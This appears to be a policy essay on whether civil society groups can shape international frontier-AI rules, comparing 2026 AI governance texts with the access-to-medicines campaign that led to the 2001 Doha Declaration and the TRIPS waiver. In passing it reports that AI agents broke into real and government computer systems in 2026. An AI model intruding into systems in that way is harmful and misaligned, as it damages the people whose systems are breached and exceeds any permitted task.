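# Can civil society groups change international rules on frontier AI? The access-to-medicines campaign as precedent

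## International rules on frontier AI and how outsiders can change them

International rules on frontier AI are the treaties, laws and joint declarations through which governments try to prevent serious harm from the most capable AI models. Nearly all date from 2023 or later, and few are binding, though that may change. On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

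Campaigners want a say in what such a framework contains, but they may well not get one, because governments negotiate treaties and a small number of companies build the models. But outsiders have changed a global rule before. Between 1999 and 2001, health campaigners and developing countries changed how governments read TRIPS, against the wishes of the drug industry and its home governments. TRIPS is the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, which obliges most members to grant 20-year patents on medicines.

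People disagree about how much of the access-to-medicines precedent applies to AI. Some think campaigners can do for AI safety what they did for medicines. Others think powerful states and companies decide, and outsiders get a hearing at most. A third group thinks the influence lies in the technical text of standards and trade clauses, which few people outside the negotiations read.

### Terms

A civil society group is an organisation outside government and business that campaigns, does research or represents people, such as a charity, a patient group or a union. In AI, these groups range from trade unions worried about jobs to LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research nonprofit.

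Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because those models keep changing, the term is awkward to use in law, where a threshold must stay fixed long enough for companies to know whether it applies to them.

An AI safety provision is a rule meant to prevent serious harm from frontier AI. Most proposals combine four kinds, and recent texts offer an example of each:

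- **A duty to test.** In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" of frontier models, in a joint text that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- **A duty to report incidents.** The AI Act, a 2024 law of the European Union, requires makers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.
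- **A duty to admit inspectors.** The same law lets the Commission demand access to a model in order to evaluate it.
- **A duty to stop.** In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 2026, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including while it is still in training.

The two examples from the AI Act are law. The other two are a request and a promise.

### What exists in December 2026

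The EU AI Act is the only cross-border text that binds frontier developers today. It covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its heaviest duties for model makers concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Makers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The EU has delayed the Act's separate obligations for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

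The only treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU in May. Eunews reported that the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three member states and one other signatory still have to ratify.

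Even then the treaty would constrain frontier companies only lightly. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets each party choose how to deal with private firms. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine has said that it will take "other appropriate measures". *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the treaty negotiations by the Berlin policy institute GPPi, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated them.

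AI summits have produced a series of declarations, none of them binding. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and companies made voluntary Frontier Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. Enthusiasm then cooled. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) recalls that the 2025 meeting dropped "safety" for "action" and that many attendees found it more like a trade show. When the G7 group of rich democracies met at Évian in June 2026, the leaders had lunch with AI executives and adopted nine declarations, but Tanner and colleagues note that the declarations left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting scheme for AI developers.

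The mood had changed by autumn, after AI agents broke into real computer systems. Besides testing, the September call by 20 countries asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The Paris Call followed on 9 November, signed by companies as well as governments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, including France, Britain, Japan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories pledged to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results, share information on serious incidents and give whistleblowers a protected channel.

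Four civil society groups also signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the call lacked teeth. The complaint is fair as far as enforcement goes, since the text sets no deadlines or penalties.

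The main UN forum on AI is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 member states took part, and companies and civil society groups also attended. The Dialogue allows participants to exchange views but has no power to make rules. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel of 40 experts, whose co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

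Guterres's request of 23 November is the most ambitious item on the list and so far the least developed. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports his suggestion that countries might begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that the companies must be accountable for what they build. A speech does not by itself start a negotiation, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will inherit the deadline.

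Most recently, in late November, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a draft resolution on AI governance over objections from the United States and the EU. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though the Russian daily Коммерсантъ puts the abstentions at 42 in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Коммерсантъ also reports that the draft was Russia's, leaves out military uses and goes to the full Assembly in December. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

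Some governments are setting up AI institutions outside the UN. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project based provisionally in Shanghai. The United States prefers a voluntary domestic arrangement, under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the remark and mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Chesterman's description of the field as "fragmented, unevenly representative, and overwhelmingly non-binding" still holds.

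### How a treaty regime changes

The medicines campaign faced much stronger rules. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995 and now has 166 members, administers a set of binding trade agreements, including TRIPS. A member that breaks one can face a legal complaint and, if it loses and does not comply, trade retaliation.

Those agreements are hard to change because changes require consensus, which any one state present can block by objecting. Silence and absence both count as consent. The WTO's founding agreement does allow votes, with a three-quarters majority required for an official interpretation or a waiver, but members almost never hold them.

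A regime of this kind can still change in at least six ways. Several of the examples below involve a compulsory licence, a government's permission to make or import a patented product without the patent holder's consent, in return for a payment to the holder.

| Route | What governments do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | Rewrite the treaty and ratify the new text | Article 31bis, the only amendment ever made to TRIPS, allows compulsory licences for export |
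| Agreed interpretation | Keep the text and state jointly how to read it | In the Doha Declaration of November 2001, WTO ministers said that members should read TRIPS in a way that supports public health |
| Waiver | Suspend a duty, usually on conditions | In August 2003 WTO members lifted a limit on exporting medicines made under compulsory licence |
| New protocol | Add a further treaty under an existing one | The 1987 Montreal Protocol added binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals to the 1985 Vienna Convention |
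| Removal of a proposed clause | Strike out a rule before it becomes law | Negotiators left a source code clause, which would have stopped governments from requiring companies to hand over software code, out of a 2024 text on digital trade |
| Non-enforcement | Leave the rule standing and stop pressing others to obey it | In June 2001 the United States dropped its WTO complaint against a Brazilian patent law |

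One route can lead to another, as when the 2003 waiver became an amendment, Article 31bis. Members adopted it in 2005, but it took effect only in 2017, once two-thirds of them had accepted it. An interpretation needs no ratification, which makes it attractive to campaigners who want quick change.

Fewer of the options in the table are open to AI campaigners. Governments can amend, interpret or waive only a treaty that exists, and the one treaty written for AI is not yet in force. The remaining options are new agreements, disputes over clauses in other treaties, and non-enforcement, which mostly works against those who want stricter rules. The EU's 16-month postponement is similar to non-enforcement.

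The health campaigners wanted governments to have more freedom under an existing binding rule, whereas AI safety groups mostly want new duties. A single objector can block a new duty when decisions require consensus.

### What counts as influence

Whether outsiders have changed a regime depends partly on what counts as change. They influence the agenda when they get governments to discuss a problem, or to discuss it in different terms. They influence wording when a phrase is in the adopted text, or missing from it, because they pressed for that. They influence conduct when governments or companies behave differently as a result, for instance when a ministry licenses a cheap copy of a drug or a laboratory delays a release. Claiming any of these kinds of influence requires showing what would have happened without the outsiders, which is usually the hard part.

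AI has become more prominent on the UN's agenda, but the increase in mentions alone does not show how much campaigners contributed. In the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from only five statements four years earlier, according to a UN count cited by the Center on International Cooperation. Campaigners had asked for that attention, but AI agents had also breached government systems that summer, and people inside the industry were calling for a slower pace of development.

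Getting a subject discussed also does not determine its priority. In more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva Dialogue, most types of contributor ranked safety first. Governments were the only type to give first place to capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI.

Changes in wording are easier to trace because drafts can be compared with final texts. The language on outside testing softened between September and November 2026. The September call would have made testing mandatory and given evaluators "sufficient access". In the Paris Call, developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements.

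The copy on the Canadian prime minister's site names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent priorities. The French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version also include verification. Someone wanted that word added or removed, but the published texts don't show who. A group that claims credit for a phrase needs drafts, minutes or testimony from people who were in the room to support the claim.

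A well-worded international text may never change what governments or companies do. The Council of Europe convention was finalized in 2024 but does not yet bind anyone. Behavior can also change without an international text. Five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreements with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on evaluating models before release, though no treaty required them to sign. For medicines, the equivalent question is whether governments used the freedom that the Doha Declaration affirmed, and whether patients got cheaper drugs as a result.

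## How the medicines campaign won the Doha Declaration

By the late 1990s doctors could keep people with HIV alive with a combination of three antiretroviral drugs, which stop the virus from multiplying. The patent holders charged between $10,000 and $15,000 for a year's treatment. Most of the 30 million people with the virus lived in developing countries, where almost nobody could pay that, and AIDS killed about 8,000 people there every day.

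Ellen 't Hoen, a lawyer who campaigned for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), describes the campaign in an article, *TRIPS, Pharmaceutical Patents and Access to Essential Medicines* (2003), and a book, *The Global Politics of Pharmaceutical Monopoly Power* (2009). Official documents confirm her account of what the texts say. Her explanations of why governments gave way need more caution because she took part in the campaign.

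### The patent rules at issue

Four provisions of TRIPS matter most here, all in the treaty text published by the WTO. Article 27 requires members to make patents available for products and processes "in all fields of technology". When the negotiations opened in 1986, 49 of the 98 members of the Paris Convention, the main patent treaty of the time, granted no patents on pharmaceutical products. Switzerland granted none until 1977 and Spain none until 1992. India granted patents on the process for making a drug but not on the drug itself, so an Indian firm could sell a copy of any medicine it learned to make by another method.

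Article 27 took that choice away. The 20-year minimum term comes from Article 33 and runs from the date of filing.

Article 31 gives governments their main way around a patent by allowing compulsory licences, although it never uses the phrase. The government must consider each case on its merits, and the patent holder must receive "adequate remuneration". Under Article 31(b), the proposed user must first seek a licence from the patent holder on reasonable commercial terms. A government can waive this requirement in a national emergency, in other cases of extreme urgency, or for public non-commercial use. The article does not limit the reasons for which a government may grant a licence.

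Article 31(f) also requires production under a compulsory licence to be "predominantly for the supply of the domestic market". This is workable for a country with its own drug factories, but a country without them has to import, and a foreign factory working under a compulsory licence could export only the smaller part of its output. The countries with the least industry therefore benefited least from Article 31.

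The effect of a monopoly on price was easy to see with fluconazole, a drug for a brain infection that strikes about one in ten people with HIV. 't Hoen's book reproduces an MSF survey from 2000 in which a capsule cost $0.29 from a Thai manufacturer and $8.25 from Pfizer in South Africa, 28 times as much. In Thailand itself the price had fallen by 97% in the nine months after three local companies entered the market in 1998. (What had protected Pfizer there was a five-year exclusivity rule, which Thailand had adopted at American request, and not a patent.)

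TRIPS was not the only cause of these prices. Developing countries that did not yet grant patents on medicines had until 2005 to start, so Indian firms could still legally copy HIV drugs in 2001. Countries where the drugs were already patented could not import the copies without a compulsory licence, and they did not know whether richer trading partners would punish them for granting one. People also disagreed about how far patents, rather than poverty and weak health services, kept Africans from getting treatment.

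### Amsterdam and Seattle, 1999

The argument over TRIPS and medicines began among specialists. In 1996 the World Health Organization's (WHO) assembly of health ministers asked it to report on what WTO rules meant for drug policy. The WHO then published a guide to putting TRIPS into national law with less harm to drug supply, although the United States and several European governments tried to stop its publication. The European Commission's trade department wrote in 1998 that "no priority should be given to health over intellectual property considerations".

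Three civil society groups turned this into a campaign: MSF; Health Action International, a network that works on medicines policy; and the Consumer Project on Technology, a US group that worked on intellectual property. In Geneva in March 1999, they held the first international meeting on compulsory licences for AIDS drugs. MSF won the Nobel Peace Prize that October and put the prize money into a campaign for access to medicines.

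On 25 and 26 November 1999, the same three groups brought 350 people from 50 countries to a conference in Amsterdam, including officials, academics and people from industry. The conference issued a statement asking the WTO to set up a working group on TRIPS and medicines, which would examine compulsory licences, production for export to countries without factories, and overly strict readings of the treaty. The WTO never created the working group, but the Doha Declaration covered most of its proposed agenda two years later.

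A delegation went straight from Amsterdam to Seattle, where WTO ministers hoped to start a new round of trade talks. In Medicines Law & Policy's *The Role of Activism in Shaping Law and Policies* (2025), the text of a speech, 't Hoen recalls that MSF's logistics staff, used to working in war zones, got campaigners around a city full of protesters. The campaigners visited country delegations and gave seminars in the delegates' hotels.

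Medicines were not on the official agenda, but two governments changed their positions. The European Commission proposed allowing compulsory licences for drugs on the WHO's list of essential medicines. This would have changed little, because only about 11 of the 306 drugs on the list were under patent in many countries. At that time, a drug could be left off the list because of its high price, and HIV drugs were missing for that reason.

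President Bill Clinton went further, promising that US trade policy would ensure that "people in the poorest countries won't have to go without medicine". The conference then collapsed with nothing adopted. A columnist in the trade magazine *Pharmaceutical Executive* suggested that the demonstrators might have helped the drug industry by contributing to the collapse.

### The suit against South Africa

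Clinton's promise had a good deal to do with South Africa. In 1997 its parliament had passed a Medicines Act that provided for transparent pricing and for the use of generics (copies sold by other makers) once a patent had run out. The Act also allowed parallel imports, which are patented products bought in a country where the patent holder sells them cheaply and brought in without the holder's permission.

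In February 1998 the national manufacturers' association and 40 mostly multinational companies (39 after a merger) sued the government, alleging that the Act violated TRIPS and the constitution. The United States held back trade benefits and threatened sanctions to get the Act repealed, and the European Commission also pressured the government.

AIDS activists in the United States made the pressure on South Africa a political liability for Vice-President Al Gore, who had pressed the country over the Act and was now running for president. Protesters came to Gore's rallies and accused US policy of killing babies in Africa. By the end of 1999 the administration had changed its policy. In May 2000 Clinton issued an executive order supporting the use of compulsory licences for HIV drugs in sub-Saharan Africa. The companies' home governments no longer supported the suit.

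The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African movement of people living with HIV and their supporters, joined the case as a friend of the court in March 2001. Demonstrators in several countries and the European Parliament told the companies to drop the case. During the proceedings, it also emerged that the companies' main objection was to a section of the Act based on a draft from a committee of experts at the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN's patent agency, which made it hard to argue that the section broke international law.

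The companies dropped their case unconditionally in April 2001. 't Hoen attributes this to both public outrage and the weakness of their legal position. Because the two coincided, we cannot tell from the record whether either alone would have been enough.

### Thailand and Brazil

The threat of trade sanctions could deter a government without a lawsuit. In 1999 Thai activists asked their government for a compulsory licence on didanosine, an HIV drug whose tablet form was under patent to Bristol-Myers Squibb. In January 2000 the United States warned Thailand against compulsory licensing. Campaigners abroad protested, and within weeks the US trade office wrote that it would not object to a licence that complied with TRIPS. The Thai government still did not grant one. It let its state drug company make only a powder, which did not infringe the patent but which patients tolerated less well. The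 US assurance was evidently not enough, and campaigners began to ask for a commitment from all WTO members.

In February 2001 the United States opened a WTO complaint against Brazil over Article 68 of its patent law, which allowed compulsory licences if a patent holder did not manufacture the product in Brazil within three years, unless local production was uneconomic. The American argument had some basis in TRIPS, since Article 27 forbids members to treat patents differently according to whether a product is imported or made locally. Brazil answered that the Paris Convention, parts of which TRIPS incorporates, allows compulsory licences when a holder fails to work a patent.

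Campaigners largely ignored the legal point and focused on Brazil's AIDS programme. Since 1996, Brazil had offered antiretroviral treatment to everyone who needed it, and 105,000 people were receiving it in 2001. AIDS deaths fell by more than half between 1996 and 1999. The programme depended on locally made drugs and on the threat of compulsory licences to lower the prices of the rest. The public debate came to be about whether Brazilians with HIV would get their medicine, rather than where companies must locate their factories.

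The United States withdrew the complaint on 25 June 2001, so no WTO panel ruled on Article 68. Robert Zoellick, the US Trade Representative, called the withdrawal part of a "flexible approach" and said an inflexible one could "put at risk the whole intellectual property rights system".

### A dollar a day

The most effective evidence came from Cipla, an Indian maker of generics. On 6 February 2001 it offered MSF the three-drug combination for $350 per patient per year, or 96 cents a day. Its price for governments was $600, or $1.64 a day. Several African governments were then negotiating with the multinationals, whose best offer was about $1,000.

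The saving is one minus Cipla's price divided by the price of the branded drugs:

| Price of the same combination from the patent holders | Saving at $350 (MSF) | Saving at $600 (governments) |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 97.7% | 96% |
| $10,000 | 96.5% | 94% |
| $1,000 (best offer to African governments) | 65% | 40% |

A programme with $1 million a year for drugs could treat between 67 and 100 people at the full branded prices, or about 2,860 at Cipla's price for MSF. The gap is much smaller in the last row of the table, which is the fairer comparison for an African health ministry in early 2001. But the patent holders offered their discount only to some countries, and only after years of pressure.

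According to 't Hoen, Cipla could offer such a low price because Brazil's production had enlarged the world market for the raw ingredients and made them cheaper. The offer was commercial and in some respects untested, since the WHO did not approve the product until December 2003. But it gave campaigners a named seller with a price, which they had lacked. Until then, companies could attribute high prices to the cost of developing and making the drugs.

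Other groups added to the pressure that spring. Students and researchers at Yale, which held the patent on the HIV drug stavudine, demanded that the university not enforce it in South Africa, where the generic cost one thirty-fourth of the branded price. Yale had earned over $40 million in royalties on the drug in 2000. It renegotiated its licence with Bristol-Myers Squibb to let generics into developing countries. The aid charity Oxfam ran a campaign named after its paper *Cut the Cost*. The paper blamed corporate lobbying for WTO rules that sacrificed the public interest, but accepted that patents helped encourage invention.

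### The African Group takes the issue into the WTO

None of these groups had a seat at the WTO, so they needed a sponsor state, a government that presents a campaign's proposal in negotiations as its own. Zimbabwe became the most important one. It spoke for the African Group, the WTO's African members, and its ambassador, Boniface Chidyausiku, chaired the TRIPS Council, where all members oversee the treaty.

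At the Council's meeting of 2 to 6 April 2001, the African Group asked for a special session on medicines. *Africa Presses WTO on Drug Patents* (Capdevila, 2001) reports that Zimbabwe's delegate, Tadeous Chifamba, said the WTO could not ignore a question that had aroused such public interest. The developing countries' paper for the session, which the campaign group Third World Network published, records that virtually all members supported the request. The companies gave up their case against South Africa in the same month.

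By the time the session opened on 20 June, 47 developing countries had signed a joint submission. Civil society groups held a press conference the day before and issued a joint statement. Third World Network described the American position as hard-line and the European Union as ready to discuss "flexibility". The African Group wanted members to temporarily stop bringing TRIPS disputes, and Norway, the most accommodating of the rich countries, suggested restraint. Zimbabwe, speaking for the African Group, proposed that ministers issue a special declaration at Doha that nothing in TRIPS should prevent members from protecting public health.

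Campaigners also supplied legal advice. Third World Network's legal adviser, Cecilia Oh (2001), wrote *TRIPS, Drugs and Public Health* with comments from experts including the legal scholar Carlos Correa. She discussed a draft with delegates from several developing countries at a meeting that Indonesia's mission hosted in June. This is good evidence that outside lawyers had access to negotiators, but it is harder to establish whether delegates copied sentences from them.

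At the Council's second session, on 19 September, the African Group and nineteen other countries proposed a full declaration, with detailed clauses on compulsory licences, parallel imports, production for export and the protection of companies' test data. The United States, Japan, Switzerland, Australia and Canada circulated a draft that stressed the value of patents for research and confined the flexibilities to crises and emergencies. The EU offered a third text, which would have let countries export under Article 30, the treaty's clause on limited exceptions to patent rights. MSF, Oxfam and Third World Network blamed the resistance on "a small number of rich countries" led by the United States. In October the British government told Parliament that the session had reached no conclusion and that the chair of the WTO's General Council would take the matter forward (Hansard, 2001).

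### The bargain at Doha

The chair, Stuart Harbinson, sent ministers a draft that left the central paragraph open. A copy dated 27 October survives in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tripstekst til ministererklæringen fra WTO-møtet i Doha* (2001). Set beside the text that ministers adopted on 14 November, published as the WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001), it shows what each side won and lost in paragraph 4:

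| Point | Option 1, closer to the African Group's text | Option 2, which the US and its allies preferred | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS and health measures | Nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent" them | Members may use the flexibility in TRIPS against "public health crises" | TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" them |
| Interpretation | TRIPS "shall be interpreted" in support of health | No such rule | TRIPS "can and should be interpreted" that way |
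| Medicines | "Ensure" access for all | "Secure affordable access" in crises | "Promote" access for all |
| Legal effect | No statement | The declaration "does not add to or diminish" rights and obligations | No statement |

The main dispute was over the word "shall". TRIPS already had a health clause, Article 8, but it permits only measures consistent with the rest of the treaty. Some rich countries feared that "nothing shall prevent" would instead create a health exception that overrode patent rights.

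TRIPS and health dominated the first three days at Doha. Most members soon made clear that they preferred Option 1, which became the basis for talks. The main supporters of Option 2 were the United States, Japan, Australia, Switzerland, Canada and South Korea, while the EU called itself an "honest broker". Switzerland objected to the phrase "for all" in the text on access to medicines, but found it awkward to argue that only some people should have access. Brazil and the United States negotiated most of the compromise. Brazil's team included Celso Amorim, who later became foreign minister. William New published Amorim's recollections in *Brazilian Legend Celso Amorim Recounts Negotiation For TRIPS Flexibilities*.

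The other paragraphs changed too, mostly in the developing countries' favour. "Public health crises" in the draft became "problems" in the final text. Ministers added tuberculosis and malaria to the diseases mentioned and inserted "without challenge" in the clause on parallel imports.

The developing countries also removed a five-year ban on WTO disputes over African countries' measures on AIDS drugs. The ban, proposed by the United States, would have protected only sub-Saharan Africa. Many saw it, together with a longer deadline for the poorest countries, as an attempt to split their bloc. They accepted the deadline, and the bloc stayed together.

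### What the Declaration does in law

The first three paragraphs of the Doha Declaration are preamble, but paragraph 3 includes a hard-won sentence in which ministers recognised concerns about the effect of patents on prices. The United States had spent two years playing down those concerns. Paragraphs 4 to 7 contain the legal substance.

Paragraph 4 is a rule for interpreting TRIPS. Members agreed that TRIPS does not and should not stop them from protecting public health, and that they can and should interpret and apply it in a way that supports their right to do so. 't Hoen takes this to mean that a country may override a patent whenever patent rules stand in the way of health. The wording is more cautious, since members also repeat their commitment to TRIPS in the same paragraph. A safer reading is that where an article of TRIPS leaves room for choice, the choice should favour health.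 A government facing a complaint over its patent law can cite the paragraph and its drafting history in its defence.

**Paragraph 5** applies that rule to particular articles. It has four parts:

- Members read each provision of TRIPS in the light of the treaty's objectives and principles. These are Articles 7 and 8, which mention social and economic welfare and public health.
- Each member may grant compulsory licences and decide the grounds for them. The conditions in Article 31, such as payment, still apply.
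- Each member decides for itself what counts as a national emergency, and an epidemic can be one. An emergency lets a government skip the prior negotiation that Article 31(b) requires. It is not a precondition for a licence, although a GlaxoSmithKline executive was still suggesting otherwise in 2007.
- Each member may set its own rules on parallel imports "without challenge". The dispute over South Africa's Medicines Act had turned largely on this point.

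In Paragraph 6, ministers recognised that countries with little or no drug industry could have difficulty using compulsory licences, a problem created by Article 31(f). They told the TRIPS Council to find an "expeditious solution" before the end of 2002. Until it did, Article 31(f) remained unchanged.

Paragraph 7 goes beyond interpretation and gives the least developed countries a new right. They did not have to grant or enforce patents on medicines, or protect companies' undisclosed test data, until 2016, instead of the original deadline of 2006. The extension covered only 30 of the WTO's members at the time, with about a tenth of the world's population. Ministers also repeated an older promise by rich countries to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the poorest countries. The United States had offered the longer deadline before Doha, but campaigners had already been asking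 for it at a workshop in Norway in April 2001, according to *Africa* (2001), a bulletin on access to treatment.

MSF welcomed the Declaration on the day, though it "would have liked to see stronger wording". Some activists were more critical. *WTO Declaration on TRIPS and Health*, a commentary on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, credited a bloc of more than 80 countries with forcing concessions, but complained that rich countries had kept out the legally binding language that most members wanted.

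### Why the rich countries gave way

The best-known explanation is that a weak coalition won by reframing the issue, or changing what people took it to be about. *Reframing the issue*, a chapter by John Odell and Susan Sell (2006), examines how countries without obvious power made significant gains against large companies and their home governments. Trade officials had treated TRIPS as protection against the theft of ideas, and the campaign made it a question of whether people with AIDS would get treatment. *A Needle in a Haystack*, a study of a later WTO dispute over Covid-19 vaccines, also credits the developing countries' success in 2001 partly to their use of human rights arguments inside and outside the WTO.

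Odell and Sell argue that if the great powers' preferences had decided the outcome, there would have been no declaration, or only an expression of sympathy. The drafts support this. The United States and its allies had their own text, which limited the flexibilities to crises and stated that nothing had changed, and ministers adopted neither point. Switzerland's trouble with "for all" is a small example of how reframing affected the negotiations, because a delegate could no longer state the opposing position without embarrassment.

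The coalition's size mattered as much as its argument. It grew from 47 countries in June to as many as 60 in September, according to Doctors Without Borders' *Access to Medicines and the Doha WTO*, and to more than 80 at Doha. Developing countries had often split when they received separate offers and threats. This time they had prepared well and acted as one bloc, and campaigners monitored each government's conduct.

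Peter Drahos, a scholar of intellectual property, warned in 2002 that such coalitions are hard to assemble and usually need a crisis to be effective, and he doubted that they threatened American and European dominance in setting standards. By 2007 he was describing Doha as a gain that an observer would not have predicted for a weak coalition, and calling the links between campaigners and developing countries pivotal. Both judgements can be right, because the coalition won the declaration with the help of a crisis.

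Reframing explains the timing less well. Campaigners had made much the same case in Seattle, when the US president was already partly persuaded, but got no text because the conference failed. By 2001 the WTO badly needed a success. Its Director-General, Mike Moore, said on the opening day at Doha that TRIPS and health could be the deal-breaker for a new round of trade talks. Lewis reported for SciDev.Net that ministers agreed the text after an all-night session, and that failure had threatened the whole meeting. Because the WTO decides by consensus, developing countries could block the round that the United States and the EU wanted.

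The contemporary evidence for this is strong, but it explains why there was a deal better than it explains what the deal said. The United States could block a text as easily as anyone, which is probably why "shall" became "should". Developing countries could have used their bargaining power on other issues, but they used it on medicines because two years of campaigning had made the issue important to their governments.

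The pursuit of consensus could also hide disagreement. For *Consensus-Seeking, Distrust and Rhetorical Entrapment*, Morin and Gold (2010) interviewed 54 people involved in the follow-up talks on medicines exports and analysed more than a hundred press releases and open letters. They found that governments and companies could not openly defend their commercial interests, as they would over tariffs, and that everyone wanted to look cooperative. No country asked for a vote, although WTO rules allowed one. The result, they argue, was a 2003 deal that the participants privately thought unworkable. Although this evidence comes from the talks after Doha, it is a reason not to treat agreement as proof that anyone had changed their mind.

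A third explanation is luck. In October 2001 someone sent anthrax through the US mail, and the United States and Canada feared a shortage of ciprofloxacin (Cipro), the antibiotic used against it. Both said they were willing to set aside the patent of its German maker, Bayer, if they found no other solution. That made it hard for them to keep telling poor countries to respect drug patents.

The anthrax scare weakened the American position at a late stage, but there is little evidence that it decided the outcome. By October the companies had dropped their suit, the United States had withdrawn its complaint against Brazil, and the African Group had tabled its text. The draft of 27 October still included Option 2, which the United States backed. Cipro was also an argument for the emergency powers that Option 2 offered, but ministers chose broader language.

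The last possibility is that the companies lost little. They had always argued that patents were not the obstacle and that a declaration was unnecessary. Their international federation officially welcomed the text. Developing countries had three-quarters of the world's people but less than a tenth of the drug market, and the least developed countries accounted for much less. The declaration left the treaty's text unchanged and the export problem unsolved. Kenneth Shadlen, in *Patents and pills, power and procedure*, argues that developing countries sought to clarify the rules because they lacked the power to revise them, and that in doing so they reinforced the global patent system. Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, had made a similar point in June.

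The companies, however, acted as though the text could harm them. After ministers agreed on the wording, American drug firms asked the US trade office to reopen the negotiations. Their federation kept warning that compulsory licences would deny patients future medicines. The sales at stake in Africa were small, but every WTO member, including larger markets such as Brazil and Thailand, was free to choose the grounds for a compulsory licence.

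## What changed after Doha

Doha left one problem for later, the limit in Article 31(f) on exporting medicines made under a compulsory licence. Governments had agreed to solve it by the end of 2002 but took eight months longer.

### The one amendment

WTO members agreed on a waiver on 30 August 2003. According to the review *Compulsory licensing of pharmaceuticals during public health crisis*, it lifted two obligations in Article 31: the export limit in 31(f) and the duty in 31(h) to pay the patent holder. The duty to pay was lifted only for the importing country, so the patent holder is paid once, on the exporting side, instead of twice.

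According to Third World Network, WTO members adopted the permanent version of the waiver, Article 31bis, on 6 December 2005, but it did not take effect until 23 January 2017. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported that Roberto Azevêdo, then the WTO's Director-General, called it "the very first amendment to WTO multilateral law". Little changed in practice when it took effect, because the waiver had been in force since 2003 and governments had used it once in that time.

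### A shipment from Canada to Rwanda

Canada was the first country to write the waiver into its own law. Canada's Access to Medicines Regime received royal assent in May 2004, and MSF said publicly that it would test the new law. By December Apotex, a Canadian maker of generics, had agreed to develop a tablet combining three HIV drugs (lamivudine, nevirapine and zidovudine).

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) has published two documents that trace what happened next. *Canada's Intervention to TRIPS Council* contains Canada's statement to the Council in October 2010, and *Canadian Experience with Compulsory Licensing under the Canadian Access to Medicines Regime* (Schouten, 2021) is a critical history. KEI is the successor to the Consumer Project on Technology, one of the groups behind the 1999 campaign.

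| Step | Where the requirement came from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Apotex agrees to develop the tablet | Its own decision, in consultation with MSF | December 2004 |
| Canada adds the product to Schedule 1, a list of drugs eligible for export licences | Canadian law | August 2005 |
| Health Canada, the drug regulator, reviews the tablet | Canadian law | December 2005 to June 2006 |
| Apotex writes to the patent holders to ask for voluntary licences | TRIPS and Canadian law | 13 July 2007 |
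| Rwanda tells the WTO what it wants to import, and how much | WTO waiver | 19 July 2007 |
| Apotex applies for a compulsory licence | Canadian law | 4 September 2007 |
| The Commissioner of Patents grants it | Canadian law | 19 September 2007 |
| Canada notifies the WTO | WTO waiver | 4 October 2007 |
| Rwanda holds a public tender, which Apotex wins | Rwandan purchasing rules | October 2007 to May 2008 |
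| Apotex ships 6,785,000 tablets | | September 2008 |
| Apotex ships 7,628,000 more | | September 2009 |

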